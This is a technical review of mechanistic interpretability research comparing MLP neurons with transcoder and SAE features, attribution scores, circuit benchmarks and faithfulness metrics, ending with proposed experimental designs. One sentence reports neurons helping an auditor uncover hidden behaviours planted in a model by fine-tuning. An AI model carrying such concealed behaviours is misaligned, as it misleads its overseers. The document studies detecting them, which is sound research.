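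The two measures can disagree because much of an MLP's output doesn't affect the next token. Suppose the output is (10, 1), and only the second number influences the prediction. A replacement that gives (10, 0) has a relative squared error of 1% but leads to the wrong prediction, while one that gives (0, 1) has an error of 99% and leads to the right one. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that extra terms in the correction improved reconstruction without improving KL, which suggests that transcoders use some of their capacity to reconstruct parts of the output that don't affect the prediction.

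The correction complicates the comparison, though, because they trained it on KL divergence as well as reconstruction, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct. As with the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, the advantage over transcoders may come from the training objective. It is convincing only if it remains when the transcoders are given the same correction.

Word pairs such as "machine learning" are the clearest case where features do something that neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 pairs from web text and chose the best single neuron and the best single transcoder feature for detecting each. The neurons had a high average AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the chance that a text with the pair gets a higher activation than a text without it. But a high AUC still allows many false positives when most texts lack the pair. If 1.2% of 100,000 such texts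 rank above the typical text with the pair, about 1,200 texts rank higher. In the text that activated each unit most, the transcoder feature was firing on the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the neuron almost never was.

This is a difference between the units themselves. There are far more common word pairs than neurons in a layer, so each pair can't have its own neuron, but a dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of entries. The gap is smaller in models with more neurons. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many MLPs but uses only a few of them on each token. Its neurons fired on the right pair 20.1% of the time.

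On 30 prompts, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at the sparsity that people normally use for graphs, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active (TopK) did not. With enough neurons the score reaches 1, because the full MLP has no error, so the choice is between a larger graph and a less complete one. A neuron graph with a lower score can still be useful. In Gemma 3 27B, a neuron graph led to units for distress and apology, which a language model had picked out from a longer list.

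### Why earlier work found neurons worse

Arora and colleagues point out that some earlier studies of circuits compared learned features with the coordinates of the MLP output, rather than with neurons in the sense used here. That choice alone made circuits about 100 times larger. The comparison in vision transformers described earlier appears to have a similar problem.

Other comparisons used the right kind of neurons but selected them badly. When Ameisen and colleagues introduced cross-layer transcoders, they compared the transcoder features with neurons selected by how strongly the neurons fired. According to Arora and colleagues, that work never ran the simplest test, tracing neurons with the same gradient-based method as the features. The community experiments showed that a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its importance. Dictionary features have less of this problem because training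 pushes most of them to zero on any given token.

Once both sides of the comparison use the right units, part of the remaining gap comes from the attribution method. In the agreement test, switching from IG to RelP with the same neurons and prompts removed the remaining gap, so that gap was not evidence about the units. The result also depends on the metric. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced the earlier finding that uncorrected neurons do worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and KL, but a linear correction reversed the KL result and not the reconstruction result.

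Interpretability studies have usually measured how well we can explain what makes a neuron fire across its whole range of activations, and neurons score worst on that measure. Their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker activations are harder. A graph that includes a neuron only when it has a large effect will mostly involve strong activations, so full-range scores make neuron graphs look less readable than they are.

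Nobody has explained away the remaining differences. Features are better for narrow concepts such as word pairs, and probably for early layers, where few features match a neuron. Results from late layers therefore don't show whether neurons or features are better for a graph of the whole model.

### The case for treating neurons as the basic unit

Three groups made a broader argument for neurons in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata argues that most neurons that look polysemantic grew outwards from a single idea, a process the essay calls recursive generalization. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would call the neuron polysemantic.

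Cammarata's evidence against old architectures comes from the last layer of InceptionV1. The Zoom In group found almost no interpretable neurons there, but Cammarata judges 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons easily interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If this result holds up, polysemantic neurons in an early image model are weak evidence about neurons in a recent language model.

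Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide measurements to go with the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but it may be larger than it sounds because a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability, as in the weight-decomposition results.

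Next, they traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output on different texts. They then clustered the resulting small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping a neuron's uses this way complements grouping neurons, because a polysemantic neuron could then join one group for each mode.

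AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That test compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. In a more demanding test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was removed, substituting these predictions for its activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

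Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs and found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers can therefore compare output vectors directly when grouping neurons from different layers. A common objection to doing this had been that each layer represents concepts in its own way.

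They also compared neurons with trained tools on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into a model.

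*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same position. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. The residual stream needs more compression because it has to carry information from every layer in far fewer dimensions. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than it saved. Linsefors adds that the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. That result comes from a four-layer model and a method that penalises extra components, so it would be worth checking on a larger model.

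On this view, a graph could combine neurons inside the MLPs with learned dictionary features for the residual stream, which has no natural set of axes.

### Objections

The debate's headline figures for the share of neurons understood, 1.7% and 90%, are not comparable, as the blogger thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything*. The first is from a 2023 study of GPT-2 XL. The second is from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, where Cammarata estimates that about another 7% of neuron poles have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a closer comparison. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The definition of "one meaning" is a larger source of uncertainty than the sample size, which gives a margin of error of only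 about four percentage points.

Neel Nanda objected that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK, and he doesn't regard the work as a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. With enough imagination, one can find a common thread in almost any set of examples, so the thread should be tested by whether it predicts something new. The pointed-shape explanation of the cat-and-car neuron does fairly well on this test, since the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Many of the other explanations have not been publicly tested this way.

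Nanda also worries about completeness. We can understand some of what a neuron does without understanding all of it, and a neuron that looks harmless could play a different role in combination with others. Addressing this worry requires testing groups of neurons, as in the joint removals that revealed the backups in the "an + vowel" group, because better descriptions of single neurons don't remove it.

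There is also older evidence that neurons are the wrong axes. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its most important principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components captured more of the network's function on two measures, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata's explanation, that old architectures produced unusually messy neurons, could account for this result. Running the same comparison on a recent network would test this.

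## Designing a comparison that could show an improvement

New methods usually change several things at once. Someone who replaces single neurons with labelled groups may also switch to a different attribution score, draw edges by a new rule and test the graphs on different prompts. If the new graphs do better, any of these changes could be the reason. A convincing comparison changes one of them at a time and gives the older method the same prompts, tuning and size budget.

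### Five claims and their controls

A new method may pick better units, group them usefully, draw the right edges, give explanations that hold on new inputs, or help people. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Better units | Keep only the chosen units, then remove only them | The older kind of unit, with the same score and budget |
| Useful grouping | Remove one group and check the effect that its label predicts | The same units shuffled into groups of equal size |
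| Correct edges | Change one node and measure the nodes it points to | The same nodes with rewired edges |
| Holds on new inputs | Fix the graph, then predict results on new kinds of input | The simplest rival explanation |
| Helps people | Give people a task with a checkable answer | A graph with the same layout and shuffled labels |

Neurons and SAE features need the same attribution score, since switching from integrated gradients to RelP was enough to close the gap between them on subject-verb agreement. The score also has to estimate the effect of the planned intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. They ranked SAE features by how their activations vary with the behaviour. Removing the top feature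 barely changed the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked this example after their main analysis, but in their wider tests, when removing a feature had an effect, gradients predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

Shuffling should keep each neuron in its layer and in the same number of groups, as in the tests of neuron communities. The researcher should remove one group at a time, because removing the groups together tests only which neurons were selected, not how they were grouped.

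One can rewire a graph by repeatedly taking two edges between the same pair of layers, such as A→C and B→D, and swapping their ends to get A→D and B→C. Each node keeps its number of edges, so a node that influences almost everything still does. If the real edge weights have a correlation of 0.6 with the measured effects of changing each node, and the rewired graphs average 0.5, then most of the agreement comes from which nodes are influential and only a little from what they connect to.

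The researcher should write down the graph's predictions for new inputs before running the model on them. The best inputs are those where the proposed explanation and a simpler one lead to different predictions, such as the sentences with two names of the same gender that exposed faulty pronoun circuits.

A study could measure whether a graph helps people by asking them to find the cue that misled a classifier. Asking which graph they prefer, as in the study with 33 participants, does not measure this. Some participants would see the real graph, some a graph with shuffled labels, and some only example images. If the real graph raised the success rate from 60% to 75%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 150 people per condition if each answered one question, and fewer if each answered many.

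### Do circuits recur, and are they specific?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested circuits in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, working out who received an object, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers kept the 10% of units with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit contained the units that were in at least half of these prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.

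They then removed each task circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. To allow for the general damage that any removal does, they also removed random units of the same number and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random units} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

If normal accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 80% without the random units and 35% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. The specificity gap compares circuits from different tasks. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 35 points on average, the gap is 25 points.

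| Units | Score | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components recur across prompts, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across prompts.

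Neuron groups might combine the two strengths. If each prompt uses one of ten interchangeable neurons, no single neuron recurs often, but a group of all ten recurs every time. But any coarse grouping raises reuse, and in the extreme case a group containing the whole layer would always recur. A fair test therefore compares the groups with shuffled groups of the same sizes.

SAE features did not solve the problem either. In Gemma-2-2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference. The specificity gaps were nearly equal, at 28.3% and 29.7% of normal accuracy. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons, partly because of the budget rule. The researchers kept 10% of all neurons, or about 24,000 per prompt, but only 10% of the features that had a score on that prompt, or about 1,100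 to 3,100. The features also came from the residual stream, so they reflect attention as well as the MLPs.

The recipient task shows that a recurring circuit can miss the computation. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the 256 features that recurred across prompts were removed, but removing each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that choose the name vary from prompt to prompt.

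Changing the attribution score changed the circuits more than changing the task did, at least for large components. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an intersection over union of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Anyone proposing a new method therefore needs to show that its circuits stay similar when the attribution score changes.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

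*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark with a private test set. One of its two tracks tests methods for locating a quantity inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Each method selects features meant to hold the quantity, and its score is how often copying their values from another prompt changes the answer as predicted. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than the model's own coordinates. The benchmark calls these coordinates neurons, but most are in the residual stream, not the MLPs.

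The other track is about finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness $f(k)$ for circuits that keep a share $k$ of the model's edges, and summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(k)\rvert\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, and a CMD of 0 is perfect. If faithfulness is 1.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.5 for the rest, CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size. CMD is 0.5, which shows the mismatch.

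In the original results, the version of EAP-IG that interpolates between inputs did best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight further methods from three teams, with no clear winner. One entry filtered out edges whose effects changed sign between samples. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, it beat EAP-IG on CPR (1.22 against 1.05) but was much worse on CMD (0.45 against 0.14).

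MAttr, from Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, took first place on the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a single ranking of the units by training on random circuit sizes, so that the top units preserve the behaviour at any size. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Suppose the right answer's logit is 2 higher than the wrong answer's in the full model and 2 lower in the fully ablated model. In a circuit with a faithfulness of 5.6, it would be 20.4 higher.

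In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (October 2026) compared MAttr's published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner. They summed 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task, so the maximum score was 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr scored 1.0. MAttr still did better on CPR and on a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and no credit for overshooting.

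Each method did best on the kind of test closest to its training, because MAttr learns by keeping a circuit and JuntaLearner by removing one. In a separate comparison of attention heads, JuntaLearner's default settings scored 0.65 for the effect of removing a circuit, against 0.55 for MAttr. Subtracting damage to other tasks lowered these scores to 0.48 and 0.36. Patching one head at a time and ranking the heads by signed effect did almost as well as JuntaLearner, scoring 0.64 before the subtraction and 0.47 after it. Ranking the same effects by absolute size gave 0.56 and 0.40, so a new method that beats the absolute ranking may do so only because it uses the sign.

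### Models with known circuits

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit behaves like the model, not whether it is the mechanism the model uses. Researchers can check a circuit against the mechanism directly if they build the mechanism into the model. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. Each has only one algorithmic circuit, so they are much simpler than a language model that performs many tasks. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real language model, but success on them is weaker evidence that it will.

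Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this kind on the recipient task. They scored methods by AUROC, the chance that an edge in the true circuit ranks above an edge outside it. The last column gives CMD for the same task in GPT-2.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
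| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching was the most faithful method in GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. The poor result may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow. Patching with averages showed the opposite pattern. A claim of improvement should therefore rest on both faithfulness tests and tests against more than one known circuit.

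One can also plant a behaviour in a real language model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) does this by fine-tuning adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Examples of a chosen behaviour updated only a designated set of units in each adapter, while all other data updated every unit. Any circuit for the behaviour should then lie inside the designated set, and the researchers checked this by removing the set and running the model on new prompts. They do not know which units in the set produce the behaviour, and some may suppress it.

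This technique could also test grouping. Researchers could plant several behaviours in separate sets of units, mix the units together, and measure how well a method sorts them back into the original sets. None of the known-circuit tests described here does this.

### Testing circuits on the model's mistakes

A circuit that always gives the right answer can look faithful to a model that is usually right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On the recipient task in GPT-2 Small, with everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The standard handmade circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors.

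Some of the missing computation lay outside the circuit. Zhang and colleagues added 63 attention-head positions to the handmade circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The extended circuit also did better than random additions of the same size and than simply shifting the output towards the wrong name. The second control is necessary because, in some of their other experiments, shifting the output reproduced at least as many errors as the more elaborate repairs did.

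Errors also more often have small margins, which makes them harder to reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers with similar margins, the gap shrank on several multiple-choice tasks but remained in every circuit they tested on the recipient task. Someone testing a new method should report both agreement rates and match the margins.

### How ablation and the size budget decide the winner

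The same circuits can rank differently in faithfulness depending on which values researchers use to replace the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues tested the circuits for the recipient task with three replacements: averages, activations from a counterfactual prompt, and constants trained to preserve the model's predictions. The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit.

| Circuit | Size | Averages | Counterfactual | Trained constants |
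|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, an automated search | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge pruning | About 264 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge pruning is furthest from 1 with averages and closest to it with counterfactual activations. Zhang and colleagues used counterfactual activations to choose the sizes of the EAP-IG and edge-pruning circuits, so both have an advantage in that column.

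In removal tests, the ranking of two methods can also reverse with the type of ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, necessity was strongly correlated between zero and mean ablation, so the broad conclusions held under both. For neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, however, RelP beat EAP-IG by 0.49 to 0.42 under zero ablation and lost by 0.36 to 0.46 under mean ablation. A difference of this size between two methods counts as an improvement only if it holds under both types of ablation.

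The outcome also depends on whether other components can compensate. GPT-2 has main attention heads that copy the right name and backup heads that take over when the main heads are missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for removing the main heads and 0.74 for removing the backups, so the backups looked more important. When they averaged over random sets of later components held at their normal values, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

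The weighting of circuit sizes can also change which result scores higher. The benchmark tests ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and weights them by the distance between them, so the range from 20% to 100% carries 80% of the weight and the range below 1% carries less than 1%. A random ordering earns a CPR of about 0.25 just because the final circuit is the whole model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues illustrate the effect of the weighting with two faithfulness curves for Qwen3-1.7B. One rises from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other stays at zero until about 1% of the model and then rises above 1. The late curve has the higher CPR (1.01 against 0.94), but the early curve scores higher (0.76 against 0.59) when circuit size is on a logarithmic scale and faithfulness is capped at 1.

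Percentages also depend on how many units are available. In Llama-3.1-8B, a budget of 0.1% allows 459 neurons but 1,049 features from a dictionary with 32,768 features per layer. Doubling the dictionary would double the number of features allowed without improving any of them. The benchmark also counts a whole node as all of its outgoing edges, so a node counts for much more than one edge, which puts circuits of nodes at a disadvantage.

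*CircuitKIT* (2026) makes it easier to test with several ablations and budgets by putting 13 circuit-discovery algorithms, six diagnostic tests and matched baselines in one software library. Researchers still need to choose the main test in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever combination favours their method.

### A proposed comparison in vision

This is a proposed design that nobody has yet reported running. It compares NeurFlow, the Visual Concept Connectome, granular circuits and shuffled NeurFlow groups in ResNet50. Researchers would draw 50 ImageNet classes at random before building any graphs. Each method would get the same 50 training images per class, and the test would use each class's 50 validation images. Building all 50 connectomes would take about 12.5 hours on one graphics card, at 15 minutes each.

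The methods produce different numbers of nodes, so the comparison would use each method's two most influential nodes in each of four layers. Two is a practical limit because the connectome averages only about two concepts in the last layer. Each granular circuit describes a single image, so the researchers would build circuits for ten of the training images and choose nodes from the combined set.

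A connectome direction can alter all 2,048 channels of the last layer, while a neuron group may alter only five. Matching the number of neurons is therefore impossible, but one can match the size of the change. Let $z$ be the layer's activation on an image and $Pz$ the part of it that belongs to the node. For a neuron group, $Pz$ contains the group's own activations and zeros elsewhere. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it is $(v \cdot z)\,v$ at each position. The intervention is

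$$z \leftarrow z - t\,Pz \qquad \text{with} \qquad t\,\lVert Pz\rVert = r\,\lVert z\rVert$$

where $r$ is the same for every method. Suppose $z$ has length 50 and $r$ is 0.1, so every change must have length 5. A group of two neurons with activations of 6 and 8 has length 10, so $t = 0.5$ and the intervention halves both activations. If a direction accounts for a length of 25, then $t = 0.2$. The researchers would test several values of $r$ and keep $t$ at or below 1, so that no intervention removes more of a node than is there. Changes of equal size can still have very different effects, as in the Gemma example, and those differences are what the experiment measures. For a baseline, they would subtract the average activation of an unrelated class, scaled to the same length.

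A vision-language model would label each node, including those in the shuffled groups, from the node's strongest image patches. People who don't know which method produced a label would mark the test images that match it. The main outcome is a score for each node: how much more an intervention lowers the class probability on matching images than on the others. If weakening a "petals" group lowers the probability of "bee" by 30 percentage points on images with petals and 10 on images without them, the score is 20. Averaging over the nodes gives one score per class for each method. Nodes whose label fits every image or none can't be scored, so the researchers should report how many there are.

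Because every method sees the same classes, one can analyse the differences class by class. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and $n$ classes, the smallest average difference that the test would detect with 80% power is about

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = 2.8 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 6 \text{ points}$$

The standard deviation of 15 points is an assumption that should be checked in a pilot with other classes. If it were 25, the test could detect only differences of about 10 points or more. At 15, correcting for three planned comparisons raises the smallest detectable difference from 6 points to about 7. Using more images per class would reduce the noise in each result but would not be a substitute for adding classes.

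The edges need a separate test on the full graphs. The researchers would weaken each earlier node by the same amount, rank the later nodes by how much they changed, and compare this order with the edge weights. They would repeat the comparison with 100 rewired versions of each graph. Using ranks avoids comparing NeurFlow's signed weights directly with the connectome's shares.

### A proposed comparison in language

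The language design, also a proposal, compares single neurons, neuron groups, shuffled neuron groups and SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B. It measures an explanation's size by the number of bits needed to write it down. Specifying one of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons takes $\log_2 458{,}752 \approx 18.8$ bits, and specifying one of 1,048,576 SAE features (32,768 in each of 32 layers) takes 20 bits. A list of 200 neurons therefore takes about as many bits as a list of 188 features.

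| Budget | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 53 | 50 |
| 4,000 bits | 212 | 200 |
| 8,000 bits | 425 | 400 |

The list is useless without the dictionary that defines the features. Each layer's dictionary has two matrices of 4,096 by 32,768, or about 268 million weights. The dictionaries for all 32 layers have about 8.6 billion weights, more than Llama-3.1-8B, and take about 137 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. Spread over a million graphs, they would still add about 137,000 bits to each, about 37 times as many as it takes to list 200 neurons.

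Counting the whole dictionary as part of the graph's complexity would make it almost impossible for features to do better in the comparison. Leaving it out would allow a dictionary to do better by storing one feature for every behaviour, which would only move the complexity out of the graph. The researchers should therefore report results with and without the dictionary's complexity included.

Counting bits can also measure the value of grouping. Suppose a graph has 200 neurons and 1,000 edges. Naming the two ends of an edge takes 15.3 bits, and storing its weight might take 8, so the edges take about 23,300 bits. Sorting the neurons into ten groups takes 664 bits, and 20 edges between groups take about 290. Including the list of neurons, the grouped graph takes about 4,700 bits and the original about 27,000. The grouping is worthwhile if the shorter graph predicts the effects of interventions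 nearly as well. Shuffling neurons between groups leaves the number of bits unchanged, so any advantage of the original groups over shuffled ones must come from which neurons are grouped together.

The test should cover 50 behaviours sampled from ordinary text, for example by clustering the model's next-token predictions. With only the four agreement tasks and the same assumed standard deviation of 15 points, it could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 21 points. The researchers would build the graphs from half of the prompts for each behaviour. On the other half, they would measure how often each circuit's top token matches the model's, separately for the model's correct and incorrect predictions, and average the two rates. They would use both RelP and integrated gradients to choose the units, and both zeros and averages to replace the rest. Attention would run normally in every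 condition.

The comparison also needs a fixed rule for the SAE's error term. Arora and colleagues included high-scoring error terms in the circuit, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* always kept the error term at its normal value. Either way, a part of the activation that no feature explains can help the feature circuit. Repeating the test with the error term replaced by its average would show how much the result depends on it.

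### What would count for and against each method

A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good. With 50 classes or behaviours and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, so a difference of 6 points in either direction can be ruled out only if the observed difference is smaller than about 2 points. In the table, "ties with" means that such a difference has been ruled out. A win counts only if it holds for every intervention size or ablation that the researchers planned.

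| Method | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow | It beats its own shuffled groups | It ties with them, so selecting the neurons did all the work |
| Visual Concept Connectome | It beats the neuron methods at equal sizes of change, and its edges beat rewired ones | Activations from an unrelated class do as well, or rewired edges do |
| Granular circuits | A circuit built from one image predicts effects on other images with the same concept | Equally active neurons from outside the circuit do as well |
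| Neuron groups in language models | They predict interventions nearly as well as single neurons in far fewer bits, and shuffled groups do not | They tie with shuffled groups |
| Single neurons | They match or beat features at equal bits, including on the model's errors | Features win even with their error term replaced by its average |
| SAE features | They win at equal bits, and win again with a dictionary trained from another random seed | The advantage disappears with the other attribution score, the other dictionary or the error term replaced |
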